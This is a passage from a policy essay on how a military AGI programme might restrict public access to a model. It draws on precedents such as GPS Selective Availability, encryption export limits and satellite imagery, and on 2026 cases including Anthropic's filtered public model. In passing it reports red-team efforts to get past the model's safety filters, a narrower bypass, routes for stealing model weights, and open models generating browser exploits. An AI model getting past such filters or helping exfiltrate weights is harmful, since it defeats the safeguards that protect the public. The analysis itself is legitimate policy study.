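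Bell licensed widely partly to look less like a monopolist, because the Justice Department had sued AT&T in 1949 for monopolising telephone equipment. AT&T settled in January 1956. The consent decree let it keep Western Electric but required it to stay out of most non-telephone businesses and to license its existing patents to other American companies royalty-free.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured how other companies used the 7,820 Bell patents that the decree opened. They counted citations in other companies' later patents as a sign that somebody had built on the inventions. They compared Bell's patents with patents from the same year and technical field that had other owners and had been cited equally often before the lawsuit began. In the first five years after the decree, citations to Bell's patents rose by about 17%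 relative to the comparison group, and young and small companies accounted for most of the rise. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already had the right to use Bell's patents, did not cite them more.

The study found benefits only outside telecommunications. Bell still ran most of the telephone network and bought its equipment from Western Electric, so competitors could use Bell's inventions for free but had almost nobody to sell telephone exchanges to.

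Equal terms helped companies that no official would have thought to select, which is a strong argument against limiting access to a short list of companies for a long time. But equal terms helped only where newcomers could enter the market. If an AGI programme shared its training methods with every American company while a few companies held nearly all the advanced chips, the others could do little with those methods.

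The comparison has limits. Patents are public, so people could already read about Bell's inventions, and the decree changed only who could use them. Citations are also a rough measure of invention. Nobody could turn a licence for a telephone relay into a weapon, whereas some companies that applied to use an AGI might be fronts for a foreign intelligence service.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two groups of scientists altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one group in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. When the groups sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, the US government asked its biosecurity advisory board to review them.

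In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the methods or the exact mutations. Health officials would arrange access to the full details for approved scientists with a legitimate need for them. This was a trusted-partner list for research knowledge. It made sense because laboratories in countries with outbreaks wanted to know which mutations to look for in birds, but a terrorist might want the same information.

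Nobody managed to build the list of approved readers. Officials would have had to decide who qualified in dozens of countries, who would judge the applications, and how to stop hundreds of readers from passing on a few lines of text. Export controls made this harder, because published research is exempt but a secret appendix sent to a foreign laboratory might need a licence. The list also raised a question of fairness, because Fouchier's group had started from a virus sample from Indonesia, and Indonesian health officials would have had to apply to foreigners for the results.

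In February 2012 experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva concluded that a restricted-access system was not practical in the time available, and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The American board looked at revised versions in March. It backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, partly because the new versions made the viruses look less dangerous than members had feared. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

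A list of approved companies for an AGI would be easier to run than the flu list if the companies got hosted access, because the programme could withdraw that access later, which is impossible once a scientist has read a paper. If the programme shared training methods instead, it would have the same difficulty as the flu officials in controlling what hundreds of readers did with them. It would also do better to decide who qualifies before it has anything to share. The flu officials began designing their list when the journals and their reviewers already had the papers, months after Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta.

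## A limited version for the public

A programme could avoid some of the arguments over who deserves access by giving everyone a version of the model. The government and its partners would get the full model, and the public would get a reduced one that couldn't do the most dangerous things, or couldn't do them as well. The United States has tried this with navigation satellites, encryption and satellite images, and Anthropic has done it with a frontier model since June 2026.

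### The error in the GPS signal

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is the closest precedent because the American military runs it and provides a free signal to the whole world. The Pentagon started the program in 1973 by combining several earlier satellite projects. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver uses the signal's travel time to calculate its distance from the satellite, and works out where it is from its distances to four or more satellites.

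GPS satellites sent one code for the public and another for the military. The designers expected the public code to be accurate to about 100 metres and the military code to about 10, so civilians would have had a less accurate version without any further restriction. But tests on the first satellites showed a smaller gap, according to *The Global Positioning System* (1995), by the National Research Council. In the late 1970s, a report by the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended limiting civilian accuracy to between 300 and 500 metres. The Pentagon chose 500, then relaxed the limit to 100 in June 1983.

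To enforce the limit, in March 1990 the Pentagon began adding an error to the public signal, a feature it named Selective Availability. The error came mainly from varying the satellites' clocks. Radio waves travel about 30 metres in a ten-millionth of a second, so shifting a clock by that much makes a satellite seem about 30 metres nearer or farther away. The Pentagon could also broadcast false data about the satellites' orbits. Military receivers used keys to remove both errors.

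The Pentagon switched off the deliberate error in the public GPS signal during the Gulf War, the first war in which the restriction might have mattered, because too few of its own troops had military receivers that could correct it. It did so again at the start of operations in Haiti, for the same reason. An AGI programme could have the same problem if many soldiers and civil servants worked on the public version because they had no clearance for the full one.

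President Clinton ended Selective Availability at midnight on May 1, 2000, which made civilian receivers more accurate without anyone having to buy a new one. Officials had expected accuracy to improve from within 100 metres to within 20, according to *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability*. Measured results were better. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* reports that 95% of a full day's readings at a station in Erlanger, Kentucky, fell within a radius of 45.0 metres on May 1 and 6.3 metres on May 3.

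### How correction stations defeated it

By then many users were using correction stations to remove the error. A correction station is a receiver at a spot whose position surveyors have measured precisely, so its operator can calculate the true distance to each satellite and find the error without a military key. If the signal gives a distance 40 metres too long, the station broadcasts that figure and nearby receivers subtract it.

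The US Coast Guard was among the first to do this, so the government was paying to remove an error that the Pentagon was adding. The Coast Guard began continuous public broadcasts from Montauk Point, New York, on August 15, 1990, according to MarineLink, less than five months after the Pentagon switched the error on. By March 1999 its broadcasts covered the coasts of the continental United States and the Great Lakes with an accuracy of 10 metres, better than the 21 metres that the Pentagon specified for its own receivers.

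The Pentagon argued that enemies would probably use the plain signal, since corrections took more skill, and that its forces could jam or destroy correction stations in a war. The National Research Council was unconvinced. Commercial services already offered accuracy close to one metre in most populated parts of the world. An enemy able to build a GPS-guided missile could also install its own small station in less than an hour and broadcast in short, faint bursts that would be hard to detect. Russia's GLONASS satellites also offered a signal with no deliberate error.

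The error mostly hurt people with no hostile purpose. The National Research Council found that some weekend sailors didn't want to pay for a receiver that could use corrections. Many telephone companies hesitated to rely on GPS for timing. In the same study, the council noted that the clock errors changed so quickly that corrections took up most of the Coast Guard's radio capacity, leaving little room for other safety messages.

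The National Research Council called reserving accurate GPS for the American military "a strategy that ultimately will fail". It advised the Pentagon to switch off the deliberate error in the public signal, jam that signal in war zones and keep the military code encrypted. In 1996 Clinton promised to end the error by 2006. The Pentagon agreed to end it early only after it had developed and tested ways to deny the signal in a particular region, according to Nextgov's *Clinton lifts GPS blinders* (2000). It could then restrict an enemy's access temporarily instead of permanently degrading the signal for the whole world.

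The Council had hoped a better public signal might also discourage rival systems. In his *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) announced a new ability to deny GPS regionally. This probably didn't reassure European governments that wanted a system the United States couldn't switch off. Their Galileo satellites began offering services in 2016.

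### What open GPS was worth

O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues (2019), in *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)*, estimated that GPS brought the American private sector about $1.4 trillion in benefits between 1984 and 2017. They gave a range of $903 billion to $1.8 trillion and advised readers to treat the total as a rough order of magnitude. They also estimated that losing GPS would cost about $1 billion a day.

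These figures compare GPS with the older navigation and timing systems that people would otherwise have used. They therefore measure the value of having any civilian signal, and nobody can say how much of the total depended on removing the error. About 90% of the benefits came after 2010, and about half of the total came from telecommunications, where companies use the satellites' clocks to synchronise wireless networks. An official in 1983 estimating the losses from a less accurate civilian signal would have thought of ships and aircraft and missed nearly all of these benefits. Officials who restrict a public AGI would probably underestimate the losses for the same reason.

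### Encryption for export

Encryption scrambles a message so only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper might have to try. A computer that could try every 40-bit key in an hour would need about seven and a half years to try every 56-bit key, and far longer than the age of the universe to try every 128-bit key.

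The US government long treated strong encryption as a weapon, because the NSA wanted to read foreign messages. Americans could use any key length at home, but companies generally needed permission to sell anything stronger than 40 bits abroad. Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* traces how the limits loosened:

| Date | What American companies could export |
|---|---|
| Early 1990s | 40-bit keys, with some exceptions for banks and foreign subsidiaries |
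| 1996 | 56-bit keys, if the company agreed to develop a key recovery system within two years |
| 1998 | 56-bit keys to nearly every country, without that promise |
| January 2000 | Keys of any length to non-government customers, in most cases after a technical review |

The last step still excluded seven countries that the United States listed as supporters of terrorism. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) also let people publish much encryption source code online without review, as long as they told the government where it was.

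Under key recovery, a third party would have held a spare key so that the police could read a message without the sender's knowledge. The public would have had strong encryption that the government could open. Businesses and privacy groups objected to the government's role in deciding who held the spare keys, and officials gradually stopped pressing for key recovery.

The weaker version failed abroad because people could get the missing part elsewhere, much as they could with the GPS error. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2015) writes in *Attack of the week* that foreigners easily got past the checks on who could download the strong version of an American web browser. Some American companies hired foreign programmers to write their encryption, since importing it was easier than exporting it. Companies also complained that making separate products for home and abroad was impractical, so the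 export limit affected what Americans got too.

The US export rules on encryption left a longer-lasting problem in web software. In the 1990s, American websites had to serve both browsers with strong encryption and browsers with the weak kind allowed for export, so programmers built in both. Many never removed the weak option after the rules changed. In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK, which let an attacker between a browser and a website make both use the weak option. Its keys had 512 bits, but they belonged to a different kind of encryption, in which that length is weak. One of the researchers broke such a key in about seven and a half hours, using $104 of rented computing.

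More than a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates were exposed when the researchers announced the flaw, according to Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015). The NSA's public website was among them. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues' *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015) describes a related flaw, announced that May, that initially affected 8.4% of the million most popular web domains.

FREAK also depended on a programming mistake in the browsers, but the export rules still put people with modern software at risk 15 years after the government had largely dropped them. Something similar could happen with AI if a public model was not allowed to look for security flaws. Hospitals and small companies would write software with it, and undetected flaws could remain in that software for years after the programme lifted the restriction.

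### Limits on satellite pictures

American companies need a government licence to operate imaging satellites, and for years the licences limited how sharp a picture the companies could sell. Until June 2014 the limit was 0.50 metres, which roughly means that each dot in a picture covered a square half a metre wide. DigitalGlobe owned a satellite that could take pictures at 0.41 metres and had to degrade them before selling them, according to *DigitalGlobe Wins Permission To Sell Higher Resolution Imagery*. The government then lowered the limit to 0.25 metres, but the company could not sell the sharper pictures from its next satellite until that satellite had been working for six months. SpaceNews reported that the White House made the decision and that the intelligence agencies had publicly endorsed it.

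Foreign competition had already weakened the case for strict limits. Russia was selling once-secret two-metre pictures by 1992, which helped persuade the Clinton administration to license sharper American satellites. The Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses* explains that, under rules adopted in 2020, officials compare each satellite with what other suppliers offer. If a capability is unique, they may restrict it for up to three years while the government finds another way to protect itself. Only the defence secretary or the secretary of state can ask for a longer restriction, and must do so personally. In July 2023 the government removed 39 conditions under this rule and kept a few at the defence secretary's request.

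This is probably the best-designed restriction of the three, because it ends unless a senior official defends it. But it didn't stop the government from restricting pictures by other means. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, the satellite company Planet Labs delayed new pictures of parts of the region by four days, and on March 9 it extended the delay to two weeks. Planet and its competitor Vantor said no government had ordered their restrictions, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. In April, this time at the US government's request, Planet began withholding pictures of Iran and much of the surrounding region indefinitely, with case-by-case exceptions (TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War*).

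Planet restored its Middle East pictures in July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). In November, Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) relayed a New York Times report of new government pressure on satellite companies to withhold sharp pictures of war zones.

A delay may well protect troops, since a two-week-old picture is little use for aiming a missile at a moving unit. Hiding pictures of damage that the enemy can see from the ground is harder to justify. CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026) reports that satellite pictures helped show that a strike on February 28, which a preliminary assessment attributed to the United States, had badly damaged a girls' school in Minab. Iran says 175 people died there. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit, said in *'It probably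 will start a precedent'* that the indefinite restriction seemed to affect the American public's understanding more than the battlefield. A military programme that decided which subjects a public AGI may discuss could similarly hide its own mistakes.

### Fable and Mythos

Mythos 5, the partners' version of the model, lacks some of the filters that Anthropic put on Fable 5, the public version. These filters are separate AI systems that check for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation. When a filter detects one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

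Anthropic reported at launch that the filters did not activate in more than 95% of Fable sessions, and that in those sessions Fable performed about as well as Mythos. Most people therefore lost far less than GPS users did in the 1990s, when the error affected every reading. But the filters sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, so a biologist might lose the better model for nearly all her work.

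Anthropic chose such a broad filter because it was no longer certain that blocking a short list of weapons questions was enough. In one test, Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. It did better than specialised models, though Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic planned to give some biologists a version with the biology and chemistry filters off and the cybersecurity filters on. This would add a third version to the two-version system. GPS could not have offered one so easily, because a satellite sends the same signal to everyone below it.

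Fable's full ability is still there behind the filters, so someone who gets past them can use it. Degraded GPS did not have this weakness, because Selective Availability was part of the signal and a civilian could only correct for it from outside. Before Fable's launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way past the filters without finding one, though Britain's AISI made progress towards one in a short test. A narrower bypass led to the June 12 order, and Anthropic's fix for it made Fable refuse more of programmers' harmless requests.

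Filtering also requires monitoring users. Anthropic keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that only become visible across many requests, and says it won't use the data for training. The consultancy Forrester pointed out in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* that the period happens to match the 30 days in Trump's executive order on AI, and that customers may now connect safety monitoring with government access to their data.

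A military-led programme would have much more trouble gaining users' trust. A GPS receiver only receives signals, so the armed forces don't learn who is using it or where, but people who used a military AGI would be sending their medical questions, business plans and unpublished research to a defence department. The programme could hire a civilian operator and forbid it to pass on the records, but many foreign customers would still doubt the promise.

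### Ways to limit a public model

The programme could reduce a public model in at least five ways, and would probably combine several.

| Method | What it costs legitimate users | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked subjects | Specialists lose the best model, and filters stop harmless requests | People get past the filters |
| Lower capability | Everyone gets worse answers | People add the missing part from elsewhere or change supplier |
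| Delay | Urgent work has to wait | Officials extend it, or the danger doesn't fade with time |
| Identity checks | Users give up privacy, and some can't prove who they are | People steal or borrow accounts |
| Caps on use | Large projects slow down or stop | People open many accounts |

Blocking subjects does the least harm when the list is short. A military programme would probably want a longer list than Anthropic's, including weapons design and code-breaking. It might also want to block AI research, because people who could use an AGI to build another would soon end the programme's monopoly. But AI research uses the same programming and statistics as weather or sales forecasting, so a filter strict enough to stop it would make the model irritating for millions of people who have no interest in building AI.

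A weaker model is safer in one respect, because it has no hidden ability for anyone to unlock. But it is hard to weaken only the dangerous abilities. Mythos predicted the virus shells through its general reasoning about biology, so removing that skill might require making the model worse at biology as a whole. The programme would also have to be careful about letting customers train their copy further. De Mooy points out that a small amount of extra training can change what a model can do without crossing a limit on computing power.

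**Delay** suits information that goes out of date, such as the position of a ship. A model that can plan a cyberattack can still plan one two weeks later, so a delay helps only if somebody uses the time to fix the software the model could attack. Delays also tend to grow. Planet's delay grew from four days to two weeks to an indefinite period in about a month. De Mooy wants a fixed maximum for government reviews of AI models, after which the developer could release the model unless officials can cite a legal power to stop it.

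Identity checks let a supplier give more access to people it trusts. They work well for a hospital's security team, which already has a public address and an employer, but badly for a dissident who can't safely give her name or a self-taught researcher whom no institution will vouch for. They also establish only who someone is, so an approved user can still be careless or dishonest.

Anthropic limited the use of Fable 5 for a commercial reason. It expected more demand than its computers could handle, so it planned to take the model out of its subscriptions after two weeks and charge for each use. As a safety measure, a cap on use might suit an AGI better than it suits today's models. Much of the programme's advantage would come from running millions of copies at once, so a person with one copy would have a very good assistant but not a weapons laboratory. The cap would also block a university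 that needed 10,000 copies to search for new antibiotics, unless it could apply for more. It would do little to prevent harm that someone could cause with a single answer.

The least harmful combination is probably a strong hosted model with a few blocked subjects, a cap generous enough for ordinary users, and identity checks only for people who want more. That would leave a teacher or an accountant with nearly the full model. But it would depend heavily on the filters, and the Fable episode shows how quickly a government can lose patience when one fails.

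### When a two-version system can last

Civilians who use correction services can get better GPS accuracy than the military does, according to *GPS Accuracy*. The armed forces still have a separate signal with better security and more resistance to jamming, which few drivers or sailors need. That signal has lasted decades, while the deliberate error in the civilian signal lasted ten years. Civilians had a strong reason to defeat the error but little reason to want the encrypted signal. Limits on a public version of AGI would have a poor chance of lasting if they made the model less intelligent for everyone, and a better one if they withheld abilities that most people would never use.

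The public version also has to be better than anything else people can easily get. Differential corrections and GLONASS undermined the deliberate error in civilian GPS, and foreign products undermined the limits on encryption and satellite pictures. A public model would compete with other companies' services and open-weight models.

The owner needs some other protection before it relaxes a limit. The Pentagon accepted accurate civilian GPS once it could jam the signal locally, and the satellite rules of 2020 give officials three years to prepare. An AGI programme could use its full model to find and repair flaws in common software, then let the public version help with security work. Biology would be harder, because nobody can patch the human immune system the way they patch software, though companies that make DNA to order could check their customers' orders.

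Finally, users need to trust that the version they rely on won't suddenly get worse. After 2000, American officials said they did not intend to use Selective Availability again, but the satellites still had the feature. In September 2007 the government announced that it would buy its next generation of satellites without it, which, according to *Selective Availability*, removed a source of uncertainty for civilian users. A model's owner can't make as firm a promise, because it can change a filter in an afternoon. Congress could at least require a programme to publish its list of blocked subjects, give notice before adding to it, and tell users whenever a weaker model has answered them, as Anthropic already does.

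## How long a restriction lasts

A restriction on a model protects people only until those it excludes can get a similar model elsewhere, though officials may keep it in force long after that, as the Pentagon did with the error it deliberately added to the GPS signal. How long a restriction stays useful depends on the catch-up time, the time between one developer reaching a capability and a rival or an open-weight model reaching it too. For the private models of 2026, that time is a few months. Nobody can measure it for a military AGI programme, because none exists, but there is some evidence about what would lengthen or shorten it.

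### How a withheld capability spreads

Rivals can get a withheld capability in five ways, and secrecy slows some of them much more than others.

| Route | What the rival gets | What secrecy does |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | The model itself | Helps, if the programme also has very strong security |
| Leaked methods | Knowledge of how to train such a model | Slows it considerably |
| Distillation | An imitation trained on the model's answers | Stops it while no outsider can use the model |
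| Independent discovery | A different model with similar abilities | Very little |
| Foreign open-weight release | A model that anyone can download | Nothing |

A military programme's biggest advantage over a company would be in preventing leaks of methods. California's courts refuse to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so an engineer who knows why a training run succeeded can take that knowledge to another laboratory within weeks. In a classified programme, that engineer could go to prison for sharing it. But some methods take only a few sentences to explain, and a rival may gain a lot just from learning that an approach works.

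OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024. It didn't publish the training method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of a comparable model, R1. OpenAI has suggested that DeepSeek distilled o1, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). If that is right, keeping o1 from the public would have denied DeepSeek that shortcut. If DeepSeek mostly worked out the method itself, secrecy would have delayed it only by hiding that such a method existed.

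People still disagree about how much Chinese developers owe to distillation, which matters because it is the one route that a programme could close completely, by giving no outsider access. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which scored close to the best American models on popular tests but much lower in cybersecurity and mathematics. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggested that this unevenness might be a sign of distillation. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On Kimi K3* agreed that Moonshot had learned from Claude's answers but considered this far from a full explanation. K3 was also the largest open model so far, and on one broad index it scored exactly where the trend for Chinese models predicted. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* similarly attributes the success of another Chinese developer, Z.ai, mainly to skill and long practice,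 as the first model in its GLM series dates from March 2021. Cutting off distillation would probably slow these companies without stopping them.

An open-weight release spreads a capability further than any other route, because it makes one developer's success available to everybody. An American programme would have no control over when such a release happened. Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it finished safety work. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), the research firm RedMonk found that developers are waiting longer between announcing a model and releasing its weights, and that their reasons are shifting from safety to business. Moonshot has also tightened its licence terms.

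Chinese companies might therefore stop releasing their best models before they reach AGI, and Beijing might order them to stop if it came to see the models as military assets. The public would then take longer to catch up, but the Chinese government would not. For now the state supports open release with a fund of about $8 billion, and foreign customers have adopted the models. According to figures that @IT relays, Chinese models' share of companies' usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. OpenRouter's customers probably care more about price than most companies do.

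### Guarding weights against a state

Theft would give a rival the finished model at once. AI Frontiers describes five levels of security for model weights, defined by researchers at RAND, an American policy institute. Level 1 keeps out hobbyists. Level 5 is meant to withstand the most capable states, which can assign a thousand or more people to a target for years. Some would attack the network while others recruited employees or tampered with hardware before delivery. Specialists might learn about a model's design from a building's power use and electromagnetic emissions. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND report, thinks a programme needs level 5 if keeping such a state out is crucial, as it surely would be for a military AGI programme.

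To reach that level, the programme would need guarded data centres cut off from the internet. It would also have to investigate the suppliers of its chips and other parts to make sure nobody had built in a back door. Staff would leave their phones and fitness trackers outside. After Edward Snowden leaked its files in 2013, the NSA began monitoring its employees for unusual behaviour and requiring two authorised people to approve high-risk actions. An AGI programme would need to do both.

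The size of a model's weights offers some protection against theft. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. If the only link out of a building carried one megabyte a second, a thief would need 18 days to send out a file that large, and a guard would have time to notice. But an insider who could plug in a portable drive could copy the file in an afternoon.

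Hiring would be harder than building the site. Full background checks can take months or years, and by one count nearly half of the top AI researchers are originally from China, so investigators might be unable to clear many of the people the programme most wanted. Others would refuse the conditions. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, predicted that top engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead. Nevo replies that most staff never need to read the full model's weights, so only small groups would have to live with the strictest rules. This arrangement makes level 5 more practical than the comparison with wartime Los Alamos suggests, but it protects the weights much better than the methods, which many more people would know.

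Security becomes much harder once outsiders can use the model. Nevo says there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet while ensuring that nobody can extract sensitive information, including the weights. Researchers have recovered parts of one OpenAI model by sending it queries. Engineers trust encryption because decades of testing have shown that a key can sign 100 million messages without being exposed, and AI models have no such record. A programme that ran its AGI only on isolated networks could plausibly protect the weights from a state. If it also offered hosted access to companies or the public, it would depend on defences that nobody has built yet.

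*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) counts insider threats and the balance between security and productivity among AI's "wicked problems", in which each attempted solution tends to create new difficulties. A laboratory that bans staff from discussing work with colleagues next door leaks less, but it also makes slower progress. Such precautions could reduce the programme's lead more than spying would.

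### Current catch-up times

For each open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched or beat its score on an index that combines many tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, but the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model.

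Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3 (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Britain's AISI had measured four to seven months for that model's predecessor, GLM-5.2, and six to ten months for most open models in 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) explains that the shorter figure comes from 70 brief tasks and the longer one from simulated attacks on whole networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, but the simulations are closer to what a real attacker does.

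The estimated lag depends considerably on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* found across 17 benchmarks that open models were four to six months behind on tests whose questions are public, and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, even unintentionally, so the three-month figure may understate the lag. When Kimi K3 came out, Mowshowitz guessed that it was six months behind overall, about twice the lag that Raschka calculated from its score.

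Even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability when progress is fast. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* (2026) describes a Lyptus Research study that measured hacking tasks by how long they take human experts. Since 2024, the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every 5.7 months. At that rate, a closed model that is six and a half months ahead of open models can handle tasks more than twice as long.

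People who download a model also have to run it. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, lists 64 or more specialised chips in its set-up for Kimi K3 and, according to Tom's Hardware, describes the model as open but not runnable by most people who hold it. A government or a rich criminal gang could buy or rent that many chips. Someone with a single home computer has to wait for a smaller model, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of earlier frontier models within about a year (*Open-weight models*). A restriction therefore lasts longer against a lone amateur than against a state.

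### Whether a secret programme would lead by more

All these figures measure from the day a closed model became available to the public. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A programme that never released its model would count its lead from the end of training, so its lead would look longer even if rivals were no slower.

Rivals might also really be slower, because they would have no answers to distil and, if the programme absorbed the American laboratories, would lose most published American research as well. Chips might matter more. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported in November that the Commerce Department had tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies, and that Z.ai had reportedly postponed releases as a result. It estimated that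 such curbs and better defences against distillation could together widen the Chinese lag to nine months. In July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for tighter controls on both chips and distillation, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*.

The nine-month figure is a forecast, and the lag shrank with the latest open model. By Raschka's method, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release and K3.1 Pro was 64. Moonshot presumably trained K3.1 Pro before the new curbs could have much effect, so models released in 2027 will be a better test of the forecast.

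An AGI could also lengthen its owner's lead by doing AI research. If a thousand copies worked on the next model while rivals still relied mostly on people, the owner might make more progress in three months than rivals could in a year. This is the strongest reason to expect a long lead, but it depends on rivals' models being much worse at research. A rival three months behind would soon have a similar research workforce.

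Davidson and Hadshar expect a single Western project to provoke more espionage and faster Chinese research, which would also shorten the lead. Researchers who failed their background checks might take their skills to a competitor. Chinese developers also share a good deal with each other. Moonshot published a technical report on Kimi K3 and some of its software for running large models, which other developers could use even if American researchers stopped publishing.

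If the programme left private American laboratories alone, one of them would probably catch up with it before any Chinese developer did. On Artificial Analysis's current index, the leading Claude model scores 65 and the best Chinese model 47, and Tom's Hardware places nearly every major Western laboratory in between. A programme that started level with those companies and let them keep their chips would probably lead by a few months at most. If it absorbed them, isolated its model and took most of the chips, it might lead publicly available models by a year or more. Both leads would be much shorter than the four years the Soviet Union took to match the American bomb.

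### What defenders can do with the time

AISI calls the lag between closed and open models "preparation time", because defenders with the best closed models can use that time to repair systems before attackers get similar tools. Anthropic's Glasswing partners got this head start in April 2026 through Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it lasted about five months.

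Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, ended it. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on a test of flaws in Google's Chrome browser, the model built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

A security fix protects users only once they install it, and that takes time. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested how well GLM-5.3 could exploit this delay, known as the patch gap. The model worked out how to attack Firefox by studying security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. It succeeded against six recent releases, at about $1,000 each. This is only one step of a real attack, because an attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website. But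 defenders who find flaws quickly and distribute fixes slowly can make some users less safe for a while.

A simple model shows how much a head start is worth. Suppose that systems whose owners have access to the restricted model make up a share c of all systems, and that flaws are spread evenly among them. Those owners fix half of their remaining flaws every h months, and nobody else fixes anything. After L months, when attackers catch up, owners with access still have a fraction 2^(−L/h) of their original flaws. The share of all flaws still open is then:

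1 − c(1 − 2^(−L/h))

With h = 2 and c = 0.6, owners with access fix about 65% of their flaws in three months. That is 39% of all flaws, so 61% remain open.

| Share with access (c) | Months to fix half (h) | Still open at L = 3 | Still open at L = 6.5 | Still open however long the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 61% | 46% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 42% | 19% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 82% | 68% | 40% |
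| 0.9 | 6 | 74% | 52% | 10% |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured c or h for the world's software. Whatever the exact values, a longer lead can't protect systems whose owners have no access. If the list leaves out 40% of systems, 40% of flaws stay open even after ten years. With h = 2, giving access to the owners of 90% of systems for three months leaves fewer flaws open than giving it to the owners of 60% for six and a half months.

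Wider access may shorten the lead, because more users mean more accounts to steal and more answers to distil. The model gives a rough estimate of how much shortening would be acceptable. If h = 2 and the lead would have been six and a half months with the short list, a longer list of defenders still leaves fewer flaws open unless it cuts the lead to less than about 2.6 months, a loss of about 60%.

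How quickly flaws are fixed matters as much as who has access. In the table, if fixing half the flaws takes six months instead of two, 74% are still open after three months, even with the longer list. Patching was already the slow part for Anthropic's partners, and a better model is little help to a hospital that can't switch off its scanners to update them. Funding the volunteers who maintain free software might therefore protect more people than another month of secrecy.

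The model leaves out several things. Because suppliers' fixes reach their customers, c should include every system whose software supplier has access. Flaws also differ greatly in importance, and an attacker may need only one. New flaws keep turning up, because people keep writing software and each better AI model finds flaws that earlier ones missed. Defenders would therefore need a new head start with every major AI model, which is a reason to prefer short, regular delays over a single long one.

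Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubts that the Mythos restriction made as much difference as its supporters thought. In early October he argued that if the weights had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", because he saw little public evidence of new harm more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. Many serious flaws in widely used software then became public, and people began calling the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it and wasn't sure that "fine" was the right word.

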